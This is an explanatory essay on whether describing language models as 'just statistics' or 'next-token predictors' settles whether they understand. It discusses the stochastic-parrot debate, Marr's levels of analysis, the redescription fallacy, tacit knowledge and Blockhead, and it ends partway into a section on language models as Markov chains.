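# What "just statistics" says, and does not say, about how language models work

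## What people mean by "just statistics", and three levels of describing a system

A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers make them by adjusting billions of numbers until the network predicts human writing well, which is why people often call them "just statistics", "just next-word prediction" or "autocomplete". The word "just" adds the inference that a statistical system cannot also understand, reason or represent anything. Whether this inference is valid depends on what the speaker is describing, which may be the task the developers set or the steps the network carries out when it runs.

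### Who uses the label

The best-known version is "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means "involving chance". *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues (2021), defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities of how those forms combine, "without any reference to meaning". Most of the paper is about harms such as biased training text, financial costs, environmental damage, and fluent output that nobody is accountable for. The definition is part of an argument that readers supply much of the coherence in a model's output, because people make sense of language by working out what a speaker intends, and they do this even when there is no speaker.

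Bender, Gebru and colleagues base their claim about the models themselves on an argument from the training data. A language pairs forms (strings of letters or sounds) with meanings, and training text contains only the forms. They also cite experiments in which researchers removed incidental cues from tests of language understanding. They take the results to show that models such as BERT, an early Google system, had passed by exploiting those cues. The experiments are evidence about how models of that period worked, while the argument from training data, if sound, applies to any model trained on text alone, whatever happens inside it.

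Margaret Mitchell and Bender, who co-wrote the paper, both returned to the phrase in 2026. In a March post titled "No, 'AI' is not a Stochastic Parrot", Mitchell limits it to language models. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, makes a related complaint that people apply the term "AI" to protein-structure predictors, chess programs and face-matching software, which are separate systems built for separate purposes. Her view of language models has not changed. In the slides for a February lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026), she repeated that they are trained to predict strings and that their only input is form.

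Sympathetic readers do not all interpret the phrase the same way. In *🎯🦜*, the artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) goes through the 2021 definition line by line and reads it more narrowly, as describing systems that produce fluent text with no informed intention and no accountability. He grants that a language model contains a model of "its own world", a closed system of patterns in how people write. He still calls it a parrot because those patterns represent our talk rather than the current state of things. So at least one defender of the phrase does not use it to mean that the model only tracks which words go together.

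Journalists often use it that way. *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (Kelsey Piper, The Argument, 2026) quotes Tyler Austin Harper of The Atlantic, who wrote that these systems produce text "not by thinking" but through statistical guesswork about "which lexical item is likely to follow another". Harper's description is deflationary, meaning that it uses humble terms and is offered as a reason to deny a richer description. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has called next-token prediction an engineering fact, and a person can accept that fact without accepting Harper's "not by thinking".

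### How developers train and run a model

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The input is a sequence of tokens. The output is a list of numbers, one for every token in the vocabulary, which add up to 1. In symbols, the model computes

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t),$$

the probability of each candidate for the next token given all the tokens so far. For the text "The Earth revolves around the", an example from *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026), a good model puts a high probability on "sun" and very little on unrelated words. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage, as *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) spells out, so anything that predicts next tokens is also a probability model of entire texts.

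The first stage of training is pretraining, on large amounts of text. The network starts with random parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and its first predictions are worthless. GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor of the models in ChatGPT, has 175 billion parameters. The training program runs the network on a stretch of real text and computes a loss for each token:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{the token that actually came next}).$$

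Suppose the network gave "sun" a probability of 0.02. The loss is then −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. If it had given 0.8, the loss would be about 0.22, and a probability of 1 would bring it to zero. The program uses calculus to work out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes the resulting loss as depending in an almost law-like way on the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computing power.

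This recipe consists of the text, the loss, the network's general architecture and the rule for adjusting its parameters. It doesn't specify how to get from "The Earth revolves around the" to a probability of 0.8 for "sun". A network might get there because "sun" often follows "around the" in its training text, because it has some internal record that connects the Earth with the sun, or through a bit of both. The loss on that token is 0.22 in all three cases.

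Older language models called n-gram models predict the next token from how often it followed the last few tokens in the training text. Their designers wrote this counting procedure themselves, so how it worked was no mystery. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) calls exactly these systems "purely statistical models", to distinguish them from the neural networks that came later. A plain table of counts has no entry for a passage that never occurred in the training text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences of five tokens, and a training text of ten trillion tokens can contain at most one in thirty billion of them. Most of the missing sequences are gibberish, but sensible long passages rarely repeat word for word either. A neural network computes an answer for any sequence that fits in its input, so it can't be a literal lookup table,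 which stores an answer for each input and computes nothing further. This doesn't rule out that the network blends short-range counts in some clever way.

To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the network again. The program can also take the most probable token every time, which removes the randomness. The "stochastic" in "stochastic parrot" therefore refers to the random draw, called sampling, which happens after the network has calculated the probabilities. That calculation is ordinary arithmetic, and the same input gives the same probabilities, apart from small rounding effects in the hardware.

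### Post-training, and why "trained only to predict text" is out of date

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which makes it a poor assistant, because in ordinary text a question is often not followed by its answer. Piper installed the pretrained version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and typed "who was the president in 1880". It continued the sentence with an invented president who resigned "under fire in his final year". When she added "answer in iambic pentameter", it produced a paragraph about a Mrs. Taylor and her letters. GPT-2 is weak by any current standard, as Piper says, so the invented history proves little. It is more informative that the model treated the instruction as text to continue.

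Developers change this in post-training, which has several parts. In instruction tuning, they train the model on example requests with good replies. This changes only the training text, not the loss. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a second network learns to predict which reply people will prefer, and its score becomes the reward for the language model. For mathematics and programming, developers can use a program to compute the reward by checking whether the final number is right or the code passes its tests.

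The arithmetic of the reinforcement stage shows what has changed. The model writes a complete answer, which earns a reward R. In the simplest version, the training program then adjusts the parameters to lower

$$-(R - b)\,\ln P(\text{token})$$

for each token in that answer, where b is a baseline such as the average reward of several attempts. The logarithm is the one from pretraining. But the token is now one that the model itself produced, and no human text exists for it to match. If the answer did better than the baseline, its tokens become more probable; if it did worse, they become less probable. Nobody is asking what came next in a document. "Trained only to predict text" was accurate for the model that Piper installed, and it is inaccurate for the ones that people now use.

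People disagree about how much this matters. Piper holds that almost all the intelligent behavior we see comes from the training done after pretraining. One of her readers replied that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage, that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution, and that almost all the information in the system was there after pretraining. Neither gives a measurement. The reader is right about the form of the output, since a post-trained model still assigns a probability to each possible next token and writes one token at a time. But Piper is right that "predictor" no longer has its original meaning, because after reinforcement learning the probabilities are no longer estimates of what some author wrote next.

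Another of her arguments seems weaker. She notes that a current model will, on request, write grammatical but very surprising text, and asks how a machine that could only give the most likely next token could do that. But the probabilities depend on everything in the input, so after a request for surprising words, surprising words are likely. Her example does count against a cruder picture, in which a word's probability depends only on its immediate neighbours.

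### Five claims inside one word

Someone who calls a language model "statistical" may be making any of these claims:

1. Developers fitted the model's parameters to data.
2. The training objective is a statistical one, an average loss over a sample of text.
3. The output is a probability distribution.
4. The model uses only surface statistics, meaning counts of which tokens occur next to or near which others.
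5. The model has no rules, no meaning and no model of the world.

In the broadest sense, which is also the standard one in the field, a system is "statistical" if its parameters are fitted to data. Bender herself uses this sense in *Artificial Intelligence*, where she describes statistical approaches as algorithms that extract patterns from training data and use them to give outputs for new inputs. A protein-structure predictor is statistical in this sense. So is an engineer's formula for a spring once she has fitted its stiffness to measurements, though the formula is a rule about springs, not a tally of past observations.

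Developers use a statistical objective to score the system. Schools that admit pupils by average mark on a multiple-choice test also use a statistical criterion, and the marks do not show how any pupil arrived at the answers. Probabilistic output does not show how a system works either. When a weather service announces a 70 percent chance of rain, most of the procedure behind that figure is usually a physical simulation of the atmosphere, which forecasters run many times from slightly different starting conditions.

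Only the claim about surface statistics is directly about the procedure, and it can be false of a system even when the first three claims are true. It is also the easiest claim to make without noticing. Harper's description of the model as guessing "which lexical item is likely to follow another" is fair as a description of a pretrained model's output. But after "not by thinking but by", the same words describe how the model produces that output, and Harper would need separate evidence for that.

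The surface-statistics claim is worth arguing over only if some possible finding could count against it. A testable version would be, for instance, that counts over the last few tokens are enough to reproduce a model's predictions, which researchers can check by comparing the model's outputs with those of n-gram rules. Someone could instead widen the claim to say that a network has only patterns in data, because it learned everything it computes from them. No discovery about the inside of a model could count against that version, which amounts to the statement that developers fitted the parameters to data.

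The last claim on the list combines separate questions. Whether a model has rules or a model of the world depends on what is inside it. Whether its text has meaning depends partly on what one thinks meaning is, and for Bender, Gebru and colleagues it involves communicative intent and people who share common ground. Their definition of the stochastic parrot joins this claim to the one about surface statistics, since "stitching together" describes a procedure and "without any reference to meaning" denies that meaning is involved. Their main argument for that denial rests on the training data, not the procedure. Because the data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener", they conclude that the text cannot rest on any intent or any model of the world. Salvaggio, who likes the paper, thinks this premise is easy to rebut, since much of the internet consists of people sharing thoughts with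 listeners. He suggests saying instead that the data capture the form of that activity but not the intent behind it. This supports the claim about intent but does less to support the claim that there is no model of the world, and he had already partly granted that there is one.

### Marr's three levels

In his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr developed a way to distinguish such claims, using a cash register as his example. At the computational level, one asks what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. A cash register adds, rather than multiplies, because the rules of addition match what we expect from shopping: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not change the bill, and neither should sorting them into two piles and paying for each separately.

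The algorithmic level describes how the machine represents numbers and which steps it performs on them. It might store prices as decimal digits and add from the right, carrying where needed, or it might use binary. It could also look up the total in a stored table that covers every pair of prices up to some limit. The implementation level describes what physically carries out the steps, such as toothed wheels, transistors, or a child with a pencil.

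"It adds" is true of all these machines, so it doesn't distinguish them, but their mistakes might. The register with the table can't add a pair of prices beyond its limit, while one with a faulty carry gives wrong answers only for sums that need carrying.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to language models. It puts the training objective at the computational level, the model's representations and processes at the algorithmic level, and its artificial neurons and circuits at the implementation level. An engineer chose the cash register's algorithm but, as Ku and colleagues stress, nobody defined the language model's algorithm in advance, and the network acquired it in training. Developers know the objective because they wrote it, and they can read off every parameter and multiplication, but they have to investigate the algorithmic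 level.

The five claims fall on Marr's levels roughly as follows.

| Claim | Level | Standing for current models |
|---|---|---|
| Developers fitted the parameters to data | Implementation: it gives the origin of the stored numbers | True |
| The objective is statistical | Computational | True of pretraining, incomplete after post-training |
| The output is a probability distribution | Computational | True |
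| The model uses only surface statistics | Algorithmic | A question for experiment |
| No rules, meaning or model of the world | Algorithmic for rules and world models; meaning lies partly outside the scheme | In dispute |

Two of these placements are loose. The implementation level is only the closest match for the fact that developers fitted the parameters, because that fact concerns a model's history and Marr's levels describe a system as it is now. Meaning is hard to place because it may require a relation between a speaker, a listener and the things they talk about. If it does, we can't settle whether a model's text has meaning by describing the machine alone.

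Piper proposes describing a language model as a machine that interprets text and finds the response its creators will most approve of, rather than as a "next-token predictor". In the table's terms, this is a better account of what a post-trained model computes and why. But apart from the word "interprets", it doesn't specify the steps any more than the old description did.

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), also calls the label a confusion of levels, but he means levels of optimization: a company shapes a training process, the training process shapes a network, and the network then produces its outputs. These levels are stages in a causal history, whereas Marr's are three descriptions of one finished system. Under either scheme, knowing what shaped a network is not enough to know what method it uses.

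People who call a language model a "next-token predictor" have already chosen a level of description. Every language model is also a "number cruncher", as *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) observes, and people who prefer "next-token predictor" do so because it captures the model's objective, which "number cruncher" leaves out. They have accepted that a true description in simple terms can miss something important, so they need a further argument for describing the model only as a predictor. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding from the simpler description alone that the system lacks a capacity.

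## Philosophical arguments: does a true description at one level settle the others?

People who argue from the label to a missing capacity usually state one premise and leave another unspoken. With both written out, the argument about understanding goes like this:

1. A language model calculates probabilities for the next token, using numbers that developers fitted in training.
2. Nothing that fits this description can understand language.
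3. Therefore a language model cannot understand language.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The conclusion also depends on the second, which is a very strong claim because it covers every system that fits the description, including those nobody has built yet. Replacing "understand" with "reason" or "represent grammar" leaves the same gap in the argument.

### The piano and the missing premise

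Arguments that skip the second premise commit the redescription fallacy. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) give the example of claiming that a model can't have some cognitive capacity because its operations are merely statistical calculations, linear algebra, or next-token predictions. They point out that a piano is a collection of hammers striking strings, but it would be silly to infer that it can't produce harmony. Harmony depends on which strings sound together and how they are tuned, and the description in terms of hammers leaves out both. They add that one could describe a brain as a collection of neural firings. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) applies the same reply to consciousness.

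Showing that the argument is fallacious doesn't show that a model has the capacity in question. A piano with randomly tuned strings also works by hammers striking strings, but it doesn't produce harmony. Millière and Buckner ask whether a model's operations, when suitably organized, carry out the same processes as a mind. They think researchers often can't answer this from the model's architecture, training objective, size and training data, and have to examine the trained network.

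Sometimes the missing premise is true. An n-gram model that looks back four tokens can't reliably make a verb agree with a subject ten tokens earlier, because the subject lies outside its window. Here a simple description is enough to show that the model lacks a capacity, because it specifies part of the procedure and anyone can check what that procedure can't do. The word "statistical" specifies almost nothing about the procedure, so a critic who relies on it has to support the missing premise in some other way.

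### The String Statistics Strawman

Linguists have had this argument in its most detailed form. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, made the case that language models can teach linguists something about language. The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 25 commentaries and a response. In that response, Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, trace many of the skeptical comments to one line of reasoning, which they call the String Statistics Strawman:

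1. Language is a generative system that builds grammatical sentences out of structured representations.
2. Language models, like Markov models, are statistical models that learn from the surface statistics of strings.
3. Noam Chomsky showed in 1957 that surface statistics can't characterize a system of that kind.
4. So language models don't model language in that sense.

N-gram models are the usual example of a Markov model. Chomsky demonstrated a limit of such models with the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical although its neighboring words almost never occur together. A simple Markov model gives it about as low a probability as the same words in reverse order, so the model's probabilities don't distinguish ungrammatical sentences from grammatical but unusual ones.

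The problem is that the argument uses "surface statistics" in two senses. In the second step the phrase describes what the model learns from, while in the third it describes everything a model has to work with. The conclusion would follow only if the second step said that language models can *use* nothing except surface statistics, which is the claim in dispute. Futrell and Mahowald compare this to reasoning that people can only represent patterns of sound because they learn language from sounds.

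Their name for the argument is slightly misleading. A straw man is normally a distorted version of an opponent's position, but here the critics have replaced the language model itself with something weaker.

Their main example is *Large language models are not about natural language*, a commentary by Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025). It came out some months before the label, so it is a target of the label and not a reply to it. Bolhuis and colleagues contrast the "probabilistic nature" of language models with the recursive function that they think the human mind uses to build hierarchical structures of thought. They trace the models back to Andrei Markov's 1913 study of vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. They conclude that a language model may quack like a duck but can never be one in its current probabilistic form. Ruling this out entirely requires the missing premise.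 Futrell and Mahowald answer that a system can be both probabilistic and hierarchical, as probabilistic grammars are.

But Bolhuis and colleagues also make arguments that the label doesn't fit. They write that children need little input and pass through stages in which they use constructions that the adults around them never use. They also hold that language models learn "impossible" languages, whose rules depend on the linear position of words, as easily as real ones. These are claims about evidence, and the two sides disagree about the evidence. Futrell and Mahowald, who took part in one of the main experiments on impossible languages, report that every impossible variant they tested was harder for models than English. They add that people in an earlier brain-imaging study learned an impossible variant of Italian about as fast and as accurately as the real language. Citing the psychologist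 Jeffrey Bowers, Bolhuis and colleagues reply to the first result that the hardest variant was randomly shuffled text, which isn't a language, and that the others differed little or not at all from English.

If Bolhuis and his colleagues are right about all of this, language models learn differently from children, which is a good reason not to treat them as models of children. But a trained model could still contain more than counts of which words go together. Their comparison of power use, 70 megawatts for a computing cluster in Memphis against about 20 watts for a human brain, is even less relevant to what a model contains, because a machine that uses far more power than a brain can still follow a grammatical rule.

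### One tiny language, two speakers

In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans invented a miniature language to show that there can be a fact about which rules a system uses, even when another system produces the same outputs. *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) describes the language, which has ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Every sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are 100 sentences. If a refers to John and F means "is bald", then Fa means that John is bald.

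Consider two speakers of a language with 100 sentences. The sentence speaker has a separate rule for each sentence, such as the rule that "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald. The word speaker has no rule for "Fa" as a whole and derives this truth condition from three other rules: "a" refers to John, "F" is true of whatever is bald, and a sentence is true if its predicate is true of the thing its name refers to. Both speakers give every sentence the same meaning, so no test of what the sentences mean could distinguish them.

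| | Sentence speaker | Word speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 100 | 20 for words, 1 for combining them |
| Sentences understood | 100 | 100 |
| Sentences lost with one sentence rule or word rule | 1 | 10 |
| New rules needed for an eleventh name | 10 | 1 |

Evans held that there is nevertheless a fact about which kind of speaker someone is. He took knowledge of a rule to be an underlying state that causes the person's responses. The sentence speaker has 100 such states, while the word speaker has 20, two of which operate whenever she understands a sentence. He counted no separate state for the combining rule. The difference should show in how people learn and lose the language. Ten well-chosen sentences, such as Fa, Gb and Hc, contain every word once, and a learner who can work out what each word contributes will understand the other 90 without having heard them. If an injury destroyed the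 word speaker's states for both a and F, she would lose the ten sentences that contain a and the ten that contain F, which makes 19 in total because Fa contains both.

Evans's language is so small that a speaker can run out of sentences, but a larger language would not necessarily help. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* quotes an example from W. V. Quine, who imagined Danish schools teaching English by two different grammars that allow exactly the same infinite set of sentences. The pupils all end up sounding alike, and both grammars fit everything they say, but each grammar guides only half of the pupils.

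With most real systems, unusual inputs can help us choose between hypotheses that fit ordinary behavior equally well. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) imagines a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. It might use ear shape (pointed or floppy) or pupil shape (slitted or round). A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would separate the two hypotheses, because the network would label it a dog if it used ears and a cat if it used pupils. Budding points out that this test improves only our description of the network's behavior and doesn't locate anything inside the network that causes it.

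### When damage misleads

Martin Davies, who developed Evans's account, found a case in which the evidence from loss leads to the wrong conclusion. The philosopher Tim Thornton recounts it in *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020). A speaker has 100 separate sentence rules, stored in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells that depend on two kinds of nutrient. We can picture each row as a name, supplied by one nutrient, and each column as a predicate, supplied by the other. If the supply to the row for the name *a* fails, she loses all ten sentences containing *a* together. Her loss looks exactly like that of an injured speaker who uses word rules, although she never had any.

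Davies thought the trouble was that the supply of nutrients has nothing to do with the information in the cells, so he also looked at how speakers revise what they know. If everyone starts using the name a for Harry instead of John, the word speaker changes one rule and understands ten sentences differently, while the speaker with the grid has to rewrite ten cells. Revision can also distinguish the word speaker from someone who has no general combining rule and has built the instructions for combining into each of the ten predicate rules. If the language changed how names and predicates combine, that person would have to revise ten rules and the word speaker only one. Thornton suspects that a sufficiently ingenious philosopher could invent a nutrient story for revision too.

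Both kinds of evidence have counterparts in research on language models. Researchers can disable part of a network and see which abilities disappear together, though the grid shows why they should be careful about what they conclude from this. They can also edit a model. In an experiment that Budding discusses, Kevin Meng and colleagues changed what a model had stored about the Eiffel Tower so that it placed the tower in Berlin. When the model then described a walk to the tower, it mentioned the Brandenburg Gate. We would expect one change to have suitable effects across many sentences in a word speaker.

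Davies denied that neural networks could have "tacit knowledge", meaning rules that a speaker can't state but that causally guide what she does. Roughly, his conditions require a state inside the system to have a describable meaning and a form that the processing responds to, and the same state must do the same job for all the inputs it concerns. Budding argues that current language models can meet these conditions, and she describes the evidence that some do as convincing but preliminary.

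Wright objects that causal evidence of this kind, even if we had it, wouldn't force anyone to talk about meaning. One could keep the list of 100 sentence rules and add that a single physical state is involved in understanding every sentence that contains *a*. This accounts for the learning and the losses without claiming that the state is *about* John. I think the objection leaves the case against a pure list of sentences intact, because anyone who adds that statement accepts that the speaker's competence is organized by words. But it does show that we need a further argument before we call that organization knowledge of meaning.

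Evans made a related concession himself. A rat that has been ill after eating a certain food avoids the food, and that is all its "belief" amounts to. A person who believes that the food is poisonous can avoid it, warn her family, or serve it to an enemy. Evans thought that tacit knowledge of a word rule resembles the rat's state, because its only job is to help the speaker use the language. Similarly, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models satisfy key conditions of several leading theories of representation, but they find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models have a mind with beliefs, desires and intentions.

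### The information a procedure draws on

Two word speakers might still differ in the order of their steps, with one looking up the name first and the other the predicate. For many purposes this difference doesn't matter, since both use the same 20 pieces of information about words. Peacocke (1986), in *Explanation in Computational Psychology*, proposed a "level 1.5", between Marr's computational level (level 1) and his algorithmic level (level 2), for descriptions that specify the information a procedure uses but not the order of its steps.

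The claim that language models use only surface statistics fits better here. People who make it usually mean that, whatever steps a model follows, the only information it uses is which tokens tend to occur near which others. Researchers can therefore test the claim without reconstructing the whole algorithm, by checking whether the model also uses something else, such as the grammatical role of a word.

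The extreme case is a machine that uses only stored answers. Ned Block described one in 1981, and philosophers now call it Blockhead. A large team with plenty of time and money writes down a sensible reply to everything a judge might say in a conversation. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It converses as well as an adult, but most philosophers agree that it isn't intelligent. Block concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behavior.

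Nobody could build Blockhead, because there are far more possible conversations of even 100 tokens than atoms in the observable universe. Deflationists can still use the example to show that good conversation alone doesn't prove understanding. But the example is a problem for anyone who argues from the label, because "it produces a suitable next piece of text" is true of both Blockhead and a person typing a reply. That description therefore can't explain why Blockhead is unintelligent. The explanation is that Blockhead looks up its replies, which is a fact about its procedure.

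### "Just" a next-token predictor

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, the philosophers Alex Grzankowski, Stephen Downes and Patrick Forber use the earlier comparison with "number cruncher" to begin an argument about function. They argue that anyone who prefers "next-token predictor" to "number cruncher" is already appealing to what developers designed the model to do. If design history is what counts, they say, we also have to include the later training, in which developers trained the model to answer questions and give advice.

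They illustrate this with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. After children played with it, the manufacturer began selling it as a toy and added colors and molds to improve it for that use, so it became a toy. WD-40 was designed to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company seems never to have changed the basic product to make it lubricate better, so on their view it remains a water displacer. Language models are like Play-Doh, because developers changed them to suit their new use. By the same standard, a chatbot doesn't become a therapist merely because people confide in it.

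This is a good argument against the word "just" when the question is what a system is *for*, but it is much less useful for finding out what happens inside the system. The chemistry of the old wallpaper cleaner did not change when the manufacturer first sold it as a toy. The argument also oddly implies that models that have only been through pretraining are still "just" next-token predictors, however elaborate their internal procedures, and that they stop being so after further training that might change those procedures only slightly.

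Their other argument concerns explanation. A model that is good at questions about baseball and one that gives baking advice are both next-token predictors, so the label can't explain why the first can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but gives bad advice on whisking eggs. They compare people who stop at the label with biologists who explained evolution entirely by competition between genes and so missed how genomes and organisms are organized. But a deflationist can reply that the two models learned from different texts. As an alternative, the authors propose that a language model also maps a "network" of associations between tokens. A deflationist could accept that too, since the surface-statistics claim was already about associations between tokens.

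Murray Shanahan, whom they quote as their example of the "just next-token" view, probably doesn't hold the position they attack. Right after his remark about an engineering fact, he writes that it is noteworthy that next-token prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems the model hasn't seen before, so he isn't using the label to deny that models can solve them. He also puts "just" in quotation marks. The argument from function would count against him only if he also claimed that no other description of a model explains anything, and the passages they quote don't make that claim.

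The paper separates this debate from the one about stochastic parrots. Calling a system a word predictor leaves open whether it is also sensitive to what the words mean. The paper also notes that real parrots mimic sounds rather than predict words.

### The humble description as a default

A careful deflationist can give up the claim that statistical systems *couldn't* understand and say instead that we shouldn't credit a model with understanding until simpler explanations have failed. Psychologists who study animals have long followed a similar rule, called Morgan's Canon after the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan. Under this rule, they don't explain an animal's behavior by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would account for it. For example, they try to rule out reflexes and simple conditioning before they credit an animal with insight. Millière and Buckner recommend the same policy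 for language models, with lookup from memory as the explanation to rule out first. So two of the best-known critics of the fallacy accept the simpler explanation as a starting point, although they go on to argue that the evidence overturns it.

A model's correct answers may come from memorization or shortcuts. Neural networks can memorize the labels of millions of items even when researchers have assigned the labels at random, leaving no rule to discover. A language model's training text may also include the questions on a test, in which case the model may score well by recalling the answers. As an example of a shortcut, Budding describes an image classifier that identified horses successfully, but researchers found that it was relying on a watermark in the dataset's horse pictures.

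Philosophers place a similar burden of proof on claims about people. Equations from physics describe how a cyclist leans into a corner, but nobody concludes that she knows the equations. For the same reason, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that those who think ordinary speakers know the rules of their grammar must show that speakers do more than conform to them.

The default is harder to apply than it looks, because "simpler" can mean two things that conflict as a language grows. Morgan's Canon favors the less sophisticated ability, while ordinary parsimony favors the smaller set of rules. In Evans's language, the sentence speaker has the less sophisticated ability, since she only recalls, but she needs 100 rules where the word speaker needs 21. With a thousand names and a thousand predicates, she would need a million rules and the word speaker 2,001. At that size, the list is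 by far the less parsimonious hypothesis, which matters especially for a network with a limited number of parameters.

A default hypothesis must also be testable. The hypothesis that a model retrieves stored answers is testable because it predicts that the model will fail on questions unlike anything in its training text. Ruling this out would not show that the model fully understands, because it may instead be using heuristics (narrow rules that work on some inputs and fail on others) or a mixture of heuristics and something more general.

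### Matching people's output is not matching their method

The gap between levels is equally a problem for enthusiasts. If describing a model's task doesn't reveal its procedure, neither does describing its results, however impressive they are. Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, another of the commentaries on Futrell and Mahowald, uses the term "argument from amazingness" for the contrary assumption that the models must work in a human way inside because they do something so human so well.

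Resnik asks us to imagine that two aliens with billions of years of separate evolution behind them come to Earth. Within a year they absorb nearly everything ever written and become excellent conversationalists. They also let scientists experiment on their brains. Resnik asks why anyone would expect to find the same mechanisms in their brains as in ours. Sharks and dolphins both have to catch prey, but sharks detect it by electric fields and dolphins by echoes.

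His example from computing is the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. A program can calculate the thirtieth number after 0 by working upward from 0 and 1, which takes 29 additions. A naively recursive program calculates each number by first calculating the two before it, from scratch every time. It repeats so much work that it needs 1,346,268 additions to get the same answer, 832,040. Someone could therefore tell the programs apart by timing them, even though their outputs are identical.

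Some researchers reply that a hard enough problem has few solutions, so different systems that solve it should converge on similar methods. Resnik doubts that this holds for language, which he thinks breaks down into very distinct subproblems. Futrell and Mahowald think it breaks down much less neatly, and they are more hopeful about convergence, though they grant that convergence in principle doesn't guarantee convergence in fact. They also reply that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal if they were given a group of sharks whose brains were easy to examine. That seems a good reason to study the sharks, but it isn't evidence that sharks use echoes.

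To justify the comparison, Resnik wants prior evidence that the two systems are alike in the ways that matter. Medical researchers use mice to study tumors because they already know that mice share the relevant cancer pathways with us, and ferrets to study influenza because they know that ferrets have similar lungs. He sees no such evidence for language models at any of Marr's three levels, and would rather use them as tools, for instance to estimate how predictable a word is to a reader.

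None of this supports the surface-statistics claim. Resnik's aliens might have a superb grasp of grammar and represent it in a way that no human brain does. Showing that models differ from us is separate from showing that they only track word counts. Bolhuis and colleagues come close to conflating the two when they conclude from differences in how children and models learn that the models are useless for linguistics.

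### Doubts about Marr's levels

These arguments rely on Marr's distinction between what a system computes and how, and some philosophers think his scheme is too neat. Gualtiero Piccinini, in *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, calls it "a mess". A computer has processors, which contain arithmetic units, which contain logic circuits, which contain gates. We can ask of each component what it computes, by what steps, and what carries out those steps. Brains also have many levels of organization, from large systems down to single neurons. On this view, there is no single algorithmic level with a single implementation level beneath it.

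Piccinini also argues that to know which steps a system takes, we need to know something about its parts and how they fit together, because not every machine can run every procedure.

Language models support his view. A programmer can write a sorting program without thinking about the chip, and can show you the program in a file. A trained network has no separate file that spells out its method. Its parameters store what it has learned, and it also carries out its steps by multiplying by them. Ku and colleagues put the artificial neurons at the implementation level. But the same parameters can run on different chips, so someone else could reasonably reserve that level for the chips and put the neurons at the algorithmic level. The word "algorithm" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the procedure that trains the network or the one that the trained network carries out. At the computational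 level, the goal could be predicting text, following instructions, or producing whatever a particular user has asked for, such as the code for a website.

Marr has defenders. *Marr's computational level and delineating phenomena* presents the computational level as a way to specify what a mechanism has to explain, which is useful however many levels the mechanism has. A commenter on Piccinini's post adds that Marr wanted to identify the facts about the world that make a computation possible, as well as its inputs and outputs. One such fact, which a visual system can exploit, is that surfaces are mostly continuous.

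The objection to the deflationary argument still holds despite these doubts, because it requires only that different mechanisms can do the same job, which is as true of gates and circuits as of speakers of Evans's language. It doesn't depend on there being exactly three levels. But Piccinini's criticism does give deflationists a possible reply. If the possible steps depend on the machinery, then a network's architecture can rule out some procedures, as a four-token window rules out long-distance agreement in an n-gram model. To make this reply, deflationists would have to prove such a limit for the kind of network that developers actually build.

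## Mathematical results: what follows from being a probability model of text

Every language model with a finite vocabulary and a finite input length is a Markov chain, a system that moves at random among a fixed set of states, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. A deflationist who wants to prove a limit on language models can start from this theorem. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) works out its consequences.

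### The Markov-chain theorem

To prove this, suppose the vocabulary has T tokens and the model reads at most K tokens at a time, its context length. Let the states be all sequences of 1 to K tokens. There are $T + T^2 + \dots + T^K$ of them, a finite number. To generate text, a program gives the current sequence s to the model, draws a token v with probability P(v | s), adds v to the end, and drops the oldest token if the sequence now exceeds K tokens. The new sequence depends only on s and v, and the probability of v depends only on s, so the sequences form a Markov chain.

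The proof doesn't depend on how a model computes the probabilities from s. It applies equally to n-gram models, for which *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) gives the same result, and to a version of Blockhead with a limit on conversation length.

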